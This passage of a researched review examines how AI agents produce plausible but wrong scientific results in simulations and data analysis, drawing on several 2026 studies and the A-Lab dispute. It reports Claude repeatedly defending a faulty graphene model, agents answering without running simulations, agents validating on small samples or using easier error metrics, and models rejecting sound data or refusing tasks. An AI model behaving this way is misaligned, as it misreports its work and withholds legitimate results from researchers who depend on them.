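The case is good evidence for building a model more than once. The useful signal was the disagreement between the SimPy programs and the FlexSim model. The three SimPy programs agreed with each other, but they all came from the same specification and contained the same wrong crane rule, so their agreement was no evidence that the rule was right. The disagreement with the FlexSim model depended partly on luck. When the researchers corrected the crane rule, they also changed two other handling rules in the specification to match how the FlexSim model ran, so the first specification had differed from that model in other ways too. If it had reproduced the model perfectly, including the mistake, the programs would presumably have returned 4.84 days and nobody would have looked further.

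Closeness to the published figure would also have been a poor way to judge the models. Before the correction, the SimuLean models nearest to 4.84 included some whose agents had openly simplified some of the rules, so a reviewer who ranked by closeness would have favored these less faithful models.

A SimPy run cost about two dollars and took 14 minutes, so a second or third model is cheap and quick to produce. Explaining why models disagree is harder, and here it required access to the original model, which one of the researchers had helped to write.

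### Sound requests, wrong physics

Some silent errors arise even when the request is sound. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In this process, methane flows through a hot furnace and its carbon settles on copper foil. The researcher added the physics in six stages, each with a numerical test to pass at the end. Chiang and He's term "false summit" refers to a simulation that converges and looks plausible but implements the wrong physics.

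Chiang and He's most striking example involves graphene growing on copper, where θ is the fraction of the copper covered. Growth has to slow down as free copper runs out, so the deposition rate must contain a factor (1 − θ). Claude's first version left this factor out. Later versions fixed some defects but introduced others, including mixed-up units and a methane concentration that ignored the simulated gas. In the last faulty version, an inverted formula for gas density made coverage reach 98.5% within half a second. The expected time is on the order of 100 seconds, so growth was about 200 times too fast. That factor is rough and may be too low, because the rates they list for the corrected model imply a time constant of about 1,700 seconds.

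The simulation converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced almost to the limit of the computer's precision. The mass balance check compares the methane that leaves the gas with the methane that the surface consumes. If the simulation uses the same reaction rate for both, the two amounts agree even when that rate is wrong.

Claude defended the results of all three faulty versions by arguing that the Damköhler number was low. This number compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the gas delivers new material. When it is low, the reaction uses too little methane to change the gas noticeably. The number is low in this furnace, which made the argument persuasive, but this does not explain why the copper filled up in half a second. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude repeated the argument. Prompted a second time, it gave a more detailed version, and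 the third time it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. The defects were discovered only when a person went through the equations and code.

Park and colleagues argue that silent errors leave no signal in the output, so only inspecting the simulation script can catch them. The graphene case suggests that this claim is too strong. Dividing the number of carbon sites per square metre by the rate at which carbon arrives gives a rough filling time, and comparing that with half a second would have exposed the problem without anyone opening the script. But someone has to make this estimate independently of the agent's explanation, which may rest on the same misunderstanding as the model.

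Both assistants also produced a false loss of methane. The gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvin and its density falls about fourfold, but they chose a transport equation that suits a gas of constant density. This error made methane disappear near the copper, where a real reaction would have consumed it. A version that suppressed this effect was worse and left only 27% of the original methane in the heated zone. Switching the reaction off reveals the error, because any methane that still disappears is an artefact. With the right equation, the difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01%.

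A wrong number can go uncorrected even longer than a wrong equation. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second, but the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube diameter determine a speed of 3.45. The test at that stage checked the shape of the flow but not its speed, so the error passed and remained through 13 more prompts. Chiang and He call this "silent drift".

The study follows one beginner through one problem, and the person who ran the simulations also classified the failures, so it cannot show how common such errors are. Better instructions helped but did not prevent every error. When the prompts included explicit requirements from the literature, the number of prompts needed for the final stage fell from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude, but the 200-fold error occurred with those requirements in place.

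Testing each step more strictly has a similar limit. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a system that verifies every step of a long simulation before moving on. In 18 runs, the system made 134 corrections, 117 of them inside the step where the fault arose. Two runs failed, both involving a fault that had passed verification in its own step. In one of them, a stress value with the wrong sign got through two layers of checks and a further review. Its size was nearly right, so the error was −198%.

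### Molecules that do not belong together

There are even more ways to make this kind of error in molecular simulations. They need a structure file of atomic positions, a topology file that lists the atoms and their bonds, and a force field, which is a set of formulas and constants for the forces between atoms. All three must describe the same material, and the force field must suit the conditions of the simulation.

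In *MDGYM*, Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) gave agents 169 molecular simulation tasks that experts had written and reviewed. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex each solved 21% of the easy tasks and 4% of the hard ones. Five human experts tried a sample of the tasks and got 87 of 95 quantities within 5% of the reference values, so the tasks were mostly sound and the failures were largely the agents' own. Both models are older than the ones in the SimuLean study, and current agents would probably do better.

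Many attempts ended without an answer, often after errors the agent could not fix in the time allowed. The answers that agents did deliver matter more for a pipeline, because the next step would use them.

| Tasks | Agent | Attempts with an answer | Attempts with a fully correct answer | Share of answers not fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Claude Code | 33% | 21% | 36% |
| Easy | Codex | 37% | 21% | 43% |
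| Hard | Claude Code | 25% | 4% | 84% |
| Hard | Codex | 24% | 4% | 83% |

About five out of six answers on the hard tasks were at least partly wrong. Agents gave some of the wrong answers without running a simulation. An agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder answered 58% of the easy tasks but ran a simulation for only 23%.

Simulation software detects some kinds of mismatch in a set-up but not others. In GROMACS, one of the two packages in the test, the most common error was a structure file and a topology file that listed different atoms, at 29% of errors. GROMACS compares the two files before it starts and stops if they disagree. It has no comparable check for whether a force field suits the material. Kumar and colleagues explain that an agent can use a force field outside the range it was fitted for, mix constants from two incompatible force fields, or leave out long-range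 electrical forces that matter. In each case the software still runs, but it calculates forces that have little to do with the real ones.

A simulation also finishes and produces output in the usual format when the simulated box is too small or the system has not settled before measurement begins. Kumar and colleagues counted errors using the software's own error messages, so their counts leave out invalid set-ups that produced no message.

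### Settings that nobody chose

A request never covers every setting, and the simulator fills many of the gaps with default values. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a default can shape a result without the user or the agent having thought about it. The paper's agent, JutulGPT, builds models of oil reservoirs from plain-language descriptions. A user asked it to simulate ten years of pumping water into a dome-shaped reservoir to push out the oil, and told it to consult them on important decisions and state all its assumptions.

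JutulGPT did this fairly well. Before writing any code, it asked about the porosity of the rock, the viscosity of the fluids, the wells and the shape of the dome, and proposed values with reasons. But it never considered whether the fluids should be compressible, and it called a simulator function that made them compressible by default. The agent's log of assumptions records only the choices the agent makes, so it contained nothing about compressibility.

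The omission mattered when other agents tried to rebuild the model. Lie and colleagues had JutulGPT write three descriptions of the finished simulation: detailed instructions for reproducing it, a technical report, and a short summary in the style of a journal article. They gave each description to a fresh agent. All three produced simulations that ran and looked physically reasonable.

The technical report left out how density depends on pressure, and the agent working from it chose incompressible fluids. In the original model, compression brought the densities of oil and water closer together, so gravity separated them only weakly. In the rebuilt model, the heavier water sank quickly and ran along the bottom of the reservoir. Both simulations are valid answers to the user's request, which did not mention compressibility. The request was therefore ill-posed, although few people would have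 noticed.

The journal-style summary wrongly gave the fluids constant densities, although the model it described had compressible fluids. The agent that rebuilt the simulation from the summary followed the text and got a different model. It also put the inner wells in different places and gave the dome a different shape, which changed the rock's pore volume. The request was to inject one pore volume of water, so the amount of water changed too.

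Even the detailed instructions did not reproduce the reservoir exactly. They specified the random seed, but the new program drew its random numbers in a different order and so created a different pattern of rock. This probably had little effect on the flow, because the rock properties varied independently from one cell to the next. In a reservoir with connected channels, a different pattern could change which wells the water reaches first.

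Lie and colleagues regard a completed run as a certificate of physical validity, because their simulator finishes only if mass is conserved and the equations have converged. The compressible and incompressible models both ran to completion. This rules out solutions that violate the model's own equations, but it doesn't show that those equations are the ones the user wanted.

People leave choices unrecorded too. Lie and colleagues cite a comparison of carbon dioxide storage simulations in which 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed description. The teams' unreported set-up choices affected the results at least as much as their documented computational choices.

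Their proposed remedy is a checklist of everything a simulation leaves to defaults, with each item either logged or confirmed by the user. The carbon dioxide system of Taverniers and colleagues does part of this by logging every default that its ordinary code supplies, along with the reason, but it doesn't log the values that the language model writes into the input file. The simulator in that study has nearly 3,000 possible input attributes. A complete checklist might therefore be too long for anyone to read, so an agent would have to work out which defaults could change the answer.

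### Judging whether a flaw in the simulator matters

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the closely related skill of deciding whether a flaw in a simulator changes the conclusion. The researchers changed one calculation in a simulator of the computer systems that run language models, for example by ignoring that several data transfers share the same network connection. The flawed simulator then recommended one of four designs for a given workload.

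The researchers arranged the workloads in 29 pairs. The two workloads in a pair shared a simulator flaw and a recommended design, and the flaw distorted the predictions for both. But the original simulator supported the recommendation for only one workload and favoured another design for the other. A model that always relies on the simulator therefore gets one workload in each pair right, and one that rejects every flawed simulator gets at most one right.

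Thirteen models tried each pair three times. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly for both workloads in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while every other model did so in fewer than half. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still selected the wrong design. Even the two best models sometimes abandoned a sound recommendation because they found a flaw that did not affect it.

The correct answers come from the original simulator, which only approximates real hardware, and all the problems concern one kind of system. Still, the result suggests that noticing and reporting a flaw may not be enough. Every simulator simplifies something, so a warning that the simulator is imperfect gives the next step little to act on unless the agent also judges whether the conclusion still holds.

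Prompting the models to check more carefully had mixed effects. Hwang and colleagues told three of them to read the relevant code and compare it with the system's specification. Two of the three then identified the flaw much more often, but their design choices did not consistently improve. Asking models to review their first answer also helped some more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors.

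## What happens when the data cannot answer the question asked?

In the simulation studies, a run could finish normally even though the model described the wrong system. Analysis of real measurements can go wrong in another way, because the data may not contain the quantity the requester wants. Fitting software can still return a best value with an error bar, because it computes the values that best match the data under its starting assumptions. If one of those assumptions supplies the missing quantity, the result looks like a measurement even though it came from the assumption.

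### Why supernovae alone cannot give the Hubble constant

Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars that reach nearly the same peak brightness, once astronomers correct for a few known differences. The fainter one looks, the farther away it is. Its redshift, the amount its light has been stretched, shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion. With many supernovae, astronomers can reconstruct the history of that expansion.

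Astronomers express brightness in magnitudes, and a larger number means a fainter object. The apparent magnitude m describes how bright a supernova looks from Earth. The absolute magnitude M_B describes how bright it would look from 10 parsecs, or about 33 light years. *Star-Crossed Labours* (2024), a comparison of supernova data sets, gives the relation between them and the distance D:

μ = m − M_B = 5 log₁₀(D / 10 parsecs)

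The difference μ is the distance modulus. In the standard model of a flat universe, D equals g(z, Ω)/H₀. Here H₀ is the Hubble constant, which is today's expansion rate, z is the redshift, and Ω is dark energy's share of the universe's energy. The function g contains everything that does not depend on H₀. Substituting this for D gives:

m = (M_B − 5 log₁₀ H₀) + 5 log₁₀ g(z, Ω) + constant

M_B and H₀ appear only inside the bracket, which is the same for every supernova. Raising H₀ by 10% lowers the bracket by 5 log₁₀ 1.1, or 0.207, and making M_B 0.207 magnitudes fainter restores it. Physically, a 10% higher H₀ puts every supernova 9% closer, which would make it look brighter, but making every supernova 17% less luminous cancels the change exactly.

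The table shows this for a supernova at a redshift of 0.05. The row for H₀ = 70 uses an M_B of −19.32, close to the values that *Spectra and Light Curves of Six Type Ia Supernovae* (2010) lists for that H₀.

| H₀ (km/s per megaparsec) | Distance (megaparsecs) | M_B | Apparent magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 300 | −20.05 | 17.33 |
| 70 | 214 | −19.32 | 17.33 |
| 77 | 195 | −19.11 | 17.33 |
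| 90 | 167 | −18.77 | 17.33 |

Every row predicts the same observation, so more supernovae or better telescopes would not help choose between the rows. That requires outside information about M_B, for example from supernovae in galaxies whose distances astronomers know by another method. The problem of finding H₀ fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition.

Dark energy, by contrast, changes the shape of the curve. Raising Ω from 0.62 to 0.72 makes supernovae at redshift 1 look 0.12 magnitudes fainter, but those at redshift 0.05 look less than 0.01 magnitudes fainter. No single shift in M_B can reproduce that difference, so the data can measure Ω well even though they cannot measure H₀.

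### Four runs and no warning

CMBAgent is an open-source system of AI agents for scientific research. In its longer mode, a planner splits the task into steps and specialised agents carry them out, with critique and retries. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave it a file from Union2.1, a public collection of 580 usable type Ia supernovae. They asked it to fit H₀ and Ω, report a mean and an error for each, and comment on the results. The comments were an obvious place for a warning.

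Four of the five runs finished. Their estimates of Ω averaged 0.722, close to the 0.720 ± 0.020 that astronomers had published from the same collection. All four also reported a value of H₀ as a measurement, with no warning that H₀ could not be determined from the supernovae. In the run that Rawat and Flek print as an example, H₀ is 69.99 ± 0.34, an uncertainty of about half a percent.

The task still scored 0.97 out of 1 for recovering the right parameters. That score covers only Ω, so the invalid H₀ did not lower it. Rawat and Flek recorded the missing warning separately, in a written assessment.

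Four runs of one system show that the failure can happen, but they don't establish how often it does. The models may also be old. Rawat and Flek do not name the models used in the supernova runs, but for a separate set of shorter calculations they name GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

### The file already assumed a Hubble constant

Rawat and Flek describe fitting H₀ as an unauthorised departure from the task, but the prompt in their appendix specifies a fit with "two free parameters", H₀ and Ω. The agents followed the prompt in fitting H₀, and their mistake was to report it without a warning.

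The paper's explanation for the H₀ value is doubtful too. Rawat and Flek call the value "prior-dominated", meaning that it reflects the range the fit allowed, 50 to 90, and not the data. The result does match the midpoint of that range, 70. But if nothing else in the fit had constrained H₀, the error would have been the standard deviation of a flat distribution over that range, 40/√12, or 11.5. The reported error is 34 times smaller, so something else in the fit must have constrained H₀.

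The likely cause is the data file, which contains distance moduli, not apparent magnitudes. Since μ = m − M_B, somebody had to choose an M_B before calculating them. *The Hubble Space Telescope Cluster Supernova Survey* (2011), which introduced Union2.1, shows this subtraction in its formula for μ. With M_B fixed, H₀ is the only unknown left in the bracket, so the software can solve for it.

There is good evidence that the chosen M_B corresponds to an H₀ of 70. *Spectra and Light Curves of Six Type Ia Supernovae*, which introduced the previous version of the collection, states its M_B values for that H₀. *Precision Measurement of The Most Distant Spectroscopically Confirmed Supernova Ia* (2012) uses the same convention in almost the same formula. *Probing spatial homogeneity with LTB models* (2014) explains that the makers of collections like Union2.1 fix the Hubble rate at an arbitrary value,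 which users must remove before fitting a cosmological model. CMBAgent's 69.99 is therefore almost certainly the 70 that the makers assumed, recovered from their file.

If the assumed H₀ had been 77, every distance modulus in the file would be 0.207 lower. The same fit would then return an H₀ of about 77, with the same estimate of Ω and an equally good match to the data. The small error bar shows only how precisely the fit to 580 supernovae recovers the assumed value, not how fast the universe is expanding.

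The agent needs to explain that the value of H₀ comes from an assumption in the file. An agent that knew the textbook problem might instead warn that the data constrain H₀ poorly, but the requester would see an error of half a percent and might dismiss the warning. A check for suspiciously wide error bars would also miss the problem.

In effect, the makers of the file had repaired an ill-posed problem before the agent saw it. The repair is harmless for anyone who wants only Ω, but the data came without an explanation of it. The Supernova Cosmology Project's *Introduction to the SCP Union2.1 Compilation* offers the table for users' own fits, but its text does not mention an assumed H₀. Rawat and Flek's prompt describes the file's columns and does not mention it either.

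People use the file in a similar way. To avoid the conflict between H₀ and M_B, *Sparse formulae for the distance modulus in cosmology* (2021) treats the file's distance moduli as already calibrated, and it lists H₀ with its fits. An agent that searched the literature could have found this precedent for what it did.

A sounder method takes little extra work. *Observational constraints from SNe Ia and Gamma-Ray Bursts on a clumpy universe* (2013) fits the same collection with a single unknown offset that absorbs both H₀ and M_B, then averages over all possible values of the offset and reports only the quantities that affect the curve's shape. *Star-Crossed Labours* takes H₀ from Planck satellite measurements and states the corresponding M_B. In both papers, the reader can see what came from the supernovae and what came from elsewhere.

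### One galaxy, five masses

Rawat and Flek also asked CMBAgent for the mass of the dark matter halo around the galaxy NGC 3198. How fast gas orbits a galaxy depends on the mass inside its orbit. The agents had to fit these speeds using a standard halo model with two unknowns, the halo's total mass and its concentration (how tightly the mass gathers towards the centre).

All five runs produced an answer, with masses ranging from about 10 billion to 8 trillion times that of the Sun. The published value is 930 billion, and no run came within five standard errors of it. Two runs gave concentrations below 2, which Rawat and Flek consider unphysical, and a third ended at the upper limit of about 30. The output of one run described a stretched-out region of possible answers in its plot, a sign that the two unknowns can offset each other. No run's estimates came with a caveat.

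The two unknowns, mass and concentration, partly offset each other. The published analysis used data that extend to only about a fifth of the halo's radius, so the total mass is partly an extrapolation. In one run, CMBAgent reported a mass of 7.9 trillion solar masses, 8.5 times the published value, and a concentration of 1.19, compared with the published 6.8. Yet at 44 kiloparsecs from the centre, roughly where the data end, the standard formula gives an orbital speed of 149 km/s for CMBAgent's halo and 155 km/s for the published one, a difference of only 4%.

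The two halos are easier to tell apart closer in, with speeds of 76 and 114 km/s at 10 kiloparsecs. The published analysis determined the mass to within a factor of about 1.4, so the question seems to have a usable answer. This task is therefore a weaker example of data that cannot answer the question than the supernova task.

The offset between mass and concentration cannot fully explain the failure either. Five correct fits with the same data, model and starting assumptions would all return the same broad range of masses. But the answers differed by a factor of several hundred, and the run printed as an example reported its mass with an uncertainty of about 13%. Some of the runs must have used different assumptions, contained errors or stopped too early, but Rawat and Flek do not determine which.

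Repeating the analysis exposes the problem with the galaxy, because the runs give different masses, but it would not expose the problem with the supernovae, because every run uses the same assumed H₀ from the file.

### Recognising a limit but not acting on it

CMBAgent never reported that the supernovae could not determine H₀. Other agents recognise a problem with the evidence but then draw a conclusion that doesn't fully account for it. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in the life sciences by giving eight models 203 tasks based on real public data. In 79 tasks, the agent judges whether a data set is fit for use, in 102 it carries out an analysis, and in 22 it proposes a hypothesis from a summary of the evidence. Many of the data sets and analyses contain planted problems, and the sound versions come with the same instructions so that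 the wording doesn't reveal which ones are flawed.

In some tasks, the correct answer is that the files cannot settle the question. One such task concerns ChIP-seq, a method that uses an antibody to pick out stretches of DNA carrying a chemical mark and then sequences them. The signal for one mark, H3K27me3, is weak and spread out. A poor antibody could cause this, but the signal for this mark also looks like that naturally. Distinguishing the two explanations requires data from a control sample or from a known amount of added material, and the files contain neither. An agent earns credit for identifying what is missing and loses credit for declaring that the antibody failed.

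Huang and colleagues graded each analysis on whether the results were correct, whether the agent recognised the problem, whether it used a suitable method, and whether its conclusion reflected the limits of the evidence. The agent got full credit for recognising the problem in 425 attempts, but in 126 of these (30%) it got only half credit for the conclusion. This share ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

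Eight models each worked on 78 flawed analyses, making 624 attempts. Fewer than half of these (at most 299) earned full credit for both recognising the problem and reflecting it in the conclusion. Half credit may mean only that a caveat was too weak, so the 30% is not a rate of false conclusions. But the gap resembles the one in the beam replies, which described a flaw and still had the status "solved".

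Objections from other models can lead a model to narrow a claim that its data cannot support. In one hypothesis task, DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed that a gene called DUSP4 carried two opposing marks at its promoter, the stretch of DNA where a gene's activity starts, and that one of them was silencing it. Other AI models reviewing the answer objected that one of the measurements covered 10,000 DNA letters on either side, so it could not show that both marks were at the promoter. DeepSeek then narrowed its claim and proposed an experiment to test whether the marks overlap. The final answer scored 95.7 out of 100. DeepSeek could evidently explain the limitation, but it did not do so in its first answer. Huang and colleagues selected this case as an example, so it does not show how often such objections work.

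### A complete list of the wrong regions

Sometimes the data can answer the question, but the software's default setting is suited to a different one. In another *DISCERN* task, the agent has to find every region of the genome that carries H3K27me3. This mark covers long, continuous stretches of DNA, but the software looks for narrow peaks by default.

The program runs successfully and returns a list that looks complete, but it has broken the long stretches into fragments and underestimated the total area that carries the mark. Counting the regions in a later step would give too high a number, and adding up their lengths would give too low a total, so two reasonable analyses of the same list could disagree about whether the mark had spread.

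The default setting affects the result even if nobody chose it, as with the compressible fluids in JutulGPT's oil reservoir. Here, though, the agent needs no outside information about the sample. It only has to know that the mark is broad and that the default assumes otherwise. It can then switch to the broad setting and check that the regions look as they should for this mark.

### Rejecting sound data

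Agents also often fail to accept sound data. *DISCERN* includes eight sound data sets, one from each field it covers, and each of the eight models judged all of them. The models correctly accepted the data in only 19 of these 64 judgments, or 30%. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of the eight sets and GPT-6 Astra accepted one.

Astra was also the best model at handling defective data, scoring 91 out of 100 compared with 84 for Opus 5. A test with only defective data would have made Astra look like the safest choice, because it would not have shown that Astra also raised doubts about nearly everything else.

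Some of these errors may be mild, because an agent loses credit for any unsupported alarm, even if it doesn't reject the data. One of the sound data sets is an X-ray protein structure without hydrogen atoms. Such structures normally lack them, and adding them is routine preparation, so calling their absence a defect counts as a mistake under the grading rules. With only eight data sets, a few strict rules like this could noticeably lower the acceptance rate.

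Other errors would damage the analysis. In a related task, one blood sample looks very different from the rest because the patient had severe COVID-19. An agent that discards the sample as a technical failure removes some of the biology being studied.

The models were less prone to this on analysis tasks that were sound, where all but the much older GPT-4.1 scored between 72 and 90 out of 100. One possible reason is that an agent asked to inspect data has learned to find something, while an agent asked for a result simply produces one. This would fit CMBAgent's silence about H₀ and Yang and Wang's finding that offering a "flawed" option increased both correct rejections and false alarms. But these studies used different models and tasks, so the explanation is tentative.

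A model can refuse a task for reasons unrelated to the quality of the data. Claude Fable 5, which Huang and colleagues analysed separately, answered only 108 of the 181 data and analysis tasks. The tasks it refused included four that all eight other models had solved perfectly. The pattern is consistent with safety restrictions on biology, although the study does not establish the cause. A pipeline that treated every refusal as a warning about the data would therefore discard sound data.

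### Testing on easier evidence

An agent can also have enough data but use only part of it to judge its own work. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) gave 15 agent set-ups eight modelling tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy. The agents built the models and reported the models' accuracy, but a separate program calculated the official scores.

In one task, the agents had to build a fast approximation to the signals from merging black holes and test it on a full validation set. Claude Opus 4.7 tested its model on 20 samples and GPT-5.4 Mini on 64. If 5% of the signals are unusually hard to model, a random set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a set of 64 has a 4% chance. An agent whose set contained none could report a small average error without having tested its model on any hard cases.

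Several agents replaced the required measure of error with a simpler one. Three of them used versions of the mean absolute error when the task required a measure based on the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight. If 99 predictions are off by 1 unit and one is off by 50, the mean absolute error is 1.5 and the root mean square error is 5.1. The choice of measure matters for one of the tasks, predicting how fast a merged black hole recoils, because the rare high speeds are harder to predict. Islam and colleagues rescored the submissions and found that the 95th-percentile error on this task was about seven times the median error.

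The agents' logs were little help in spotting such problems. Islam and colleagues searched them for 21 kinds of phrase that would indicate a negative result and found none in the logs of nine of the 13 agents with official scores, even though some of the logs ran to thousands of words. Some of these agents may have admitted a negative result in words the search didn't cover.

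## What happens when experiments start from a false premise?

An experiment determines which data are collected, so an agent that plans one around a false premise may never make the observation that would expose the mistake. By contrast, someone who distrusts an analysis can reanalyse the same data.

### A yellow liquid and a missing tube

Suppose a pipeline has to find the pH at which a bacterial enzyme works best. The enzyme splits a colourless compound, p-nitrophenyl acetate, and one of the products is yellow. Under the specification, the agent treats the yellow colour as a measure of the enzyme's activity. That premise is false, because the compound also splits in water without the enzyme, and does so faster as the pH rises.

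The agent puts both bacterial extract and compound in every tube. It leaves out the usual control, a tube with the compound but no extract, because that tube would stay colourless if the premise were true. It measures how much light each tube absorbs, which shows how much yellow product there is but not what made it. It stops at each pH once three repeats agree to within 5%. These invented readings show what could happen:

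| pH | Extract and compound | Compound alone (never measured) | Colour due to the enzyme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The agent has only the second column, so it reports that the enzyme works best at pH 9. The enzyme works best at pH 8, and at pH 9 it produces only a seventh of the colour. The repeats agree because the compound splits by itself at the same rate in all of them. If a later step looks for even better conditions, it will probably try pH 10, where even more of the colour comes from the compound splitting by itself.

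Even an agent that weighed its evidence perfectly could not detect the error, because all its readings fit the false premise. Testing one more tube at each pH would reveal the error.

### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

A similar missing comparison was central to a dispute over a real autonomous laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, which records the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays. The team originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days (Chemistry World, 2024).

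The researchers chose their targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated compounds. They looked for entries predicted to be stable, or nearly so, that were missing from a standard database of known crystal structures. The Materials Project lists every compound as ordered, with each kind of atom in its own fixed positions, because the calculations cannot handle a position that holds a fraction of an atom. In real crystals, similar metals often share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. A structure can therefore be missing from the database of known structures because it is new, or because chemists already know the compound in its disordered form.

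The A-Lab stopped working on a target when its analysis put the yield above 50% or when it ran out of recipes. Neither condition tested whether the atoms had the predicted order.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claim to a new material has to rule out known materials that would explain the same measurements. One example is Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal would produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, which the A-Lab's pattern lacks. The pattern matches a long-studied blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, in which the two metals share positions in the crystal.

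The crystal's repeating unit in this sample is 4.203 ångströms wide, compared with 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. Interpolating between the two gives a blend with 74% magnesium, almost exactly the three-to-one ratio in the recipe. A test of the composition would therefore have supported the claim, even though the sample lacked the ordering that would have made it new.

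Leeman and colleagues examined 36 compounds that the original paper counted as successes and found at least one of four problems, sometimes more than one, in 35 of them.

| Problem | Compounds | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | Targets |
| Very poor fit between the model and the X-ray data | 18 | Analysis |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Analysis |
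| Compound already in the database of known crystals | 3 | Targets |

The categories in the last column overlap. The ordered targets came from the database, but a better analysis could have caught many of them, as the missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄ shows. For some compounds, X-rays alone could not have distinguished the ordered structure from a disordered one. For example, the predicted compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen has almost the same X-ray pattern as a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow.

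When the automated fit was poor, the A-Lab researchers analysed the data manually. Where they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target instead, and they counted the synthesis as a success if the composition and crystal structure stayed the same. The paper's methods section disclosed this repair, but a reader who saw only the headline count would not have known about it.

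### The reply and the correction

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in December 2023. He posted more data supporting the results and accepted that a person could do a better X-ray analysis, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the new data as evidence that the compounds had the right ingredients. That would not settle a case like Mg₃NiO₄, where the critics accept the ingredients but dispute the ordering of the atoms.

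A formal correction followed in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns manually, and reviewers assessed the results. The reanalysis confirmed 36 successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could explain their patterns too. The corrected success rate is 63%, down from 71%. (These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36, which included two compounds made with human help and left out some with low yields.)

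The A-Lab's makers do not defend the claim that it discovered dozens of materials new to science, so that claim is no longer in dispute. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Under the corrected paper's criteria, making a partially disordered version of a target is a success, even if chemists have known that version for decades, but the critics would call it a failure to make the predicted compound.

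The two groups also disagree about what some of the powders contained. Szymanski and colleagues write that in all 36 confirmed cases they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues had explained many of the same patterns with known compounds, but they worked from points digitised from published plots and did not call their fits definitive. The reanalysis by Szymanski and colleagues deserves more weight on this question because it used the original measurements and came later, although they were judging their own laboratory's work.

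The same assumption about order has caused problems elsewhere. Microsoft used its AI system MatterGen to predict a supposedly new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and chemists then made it in a disordered form. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and had been in MatterGen's training data.

### Runs spent on a target that may not be stable

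A false premise can also waste experiments when they don't produce the target. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the calculated stability was wrong for three of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make. For one of these, BaGdCrFeO₆, they report in their supplement that the A-Lab tried four recipes at 1,000 °C, the same four at 700 °C, a fifth at 700 °C and two of the five at 800 °C. After these 11 runs, it had no distinct reaction routes left to try, and the target was recorded as "failed".

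The A-Lab's rules allowed it to succeed or to run out of routes, but not to report that the target might be unstable. The researchers raised that possibility afterwards. For another of the three targets, a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen, every attempt produced LaMnO₃, which the database listed as highly unstable although chemists make it routinely. These results were useful because they pointed strongly to an error in the database, but a person had to recognise it.

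### How often agents use the evidence they collect

The enzyme agent had no evidence against its premise, but agents may also collect such evidence and then fail to use it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure in eight kinds of task, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. In some tasks, the agent carried out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. In others, it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

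The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times and selected 626 transcripts to study the reasoning more closely. (Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and recorded how the steps connected. When experts checked 25 transcripts, they agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

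In 68% of the transcripts, the agent collected evidence and went on without using it. It stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53%, and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%. The models differed considerably:

| Share of transcripts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence collected but not used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
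| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

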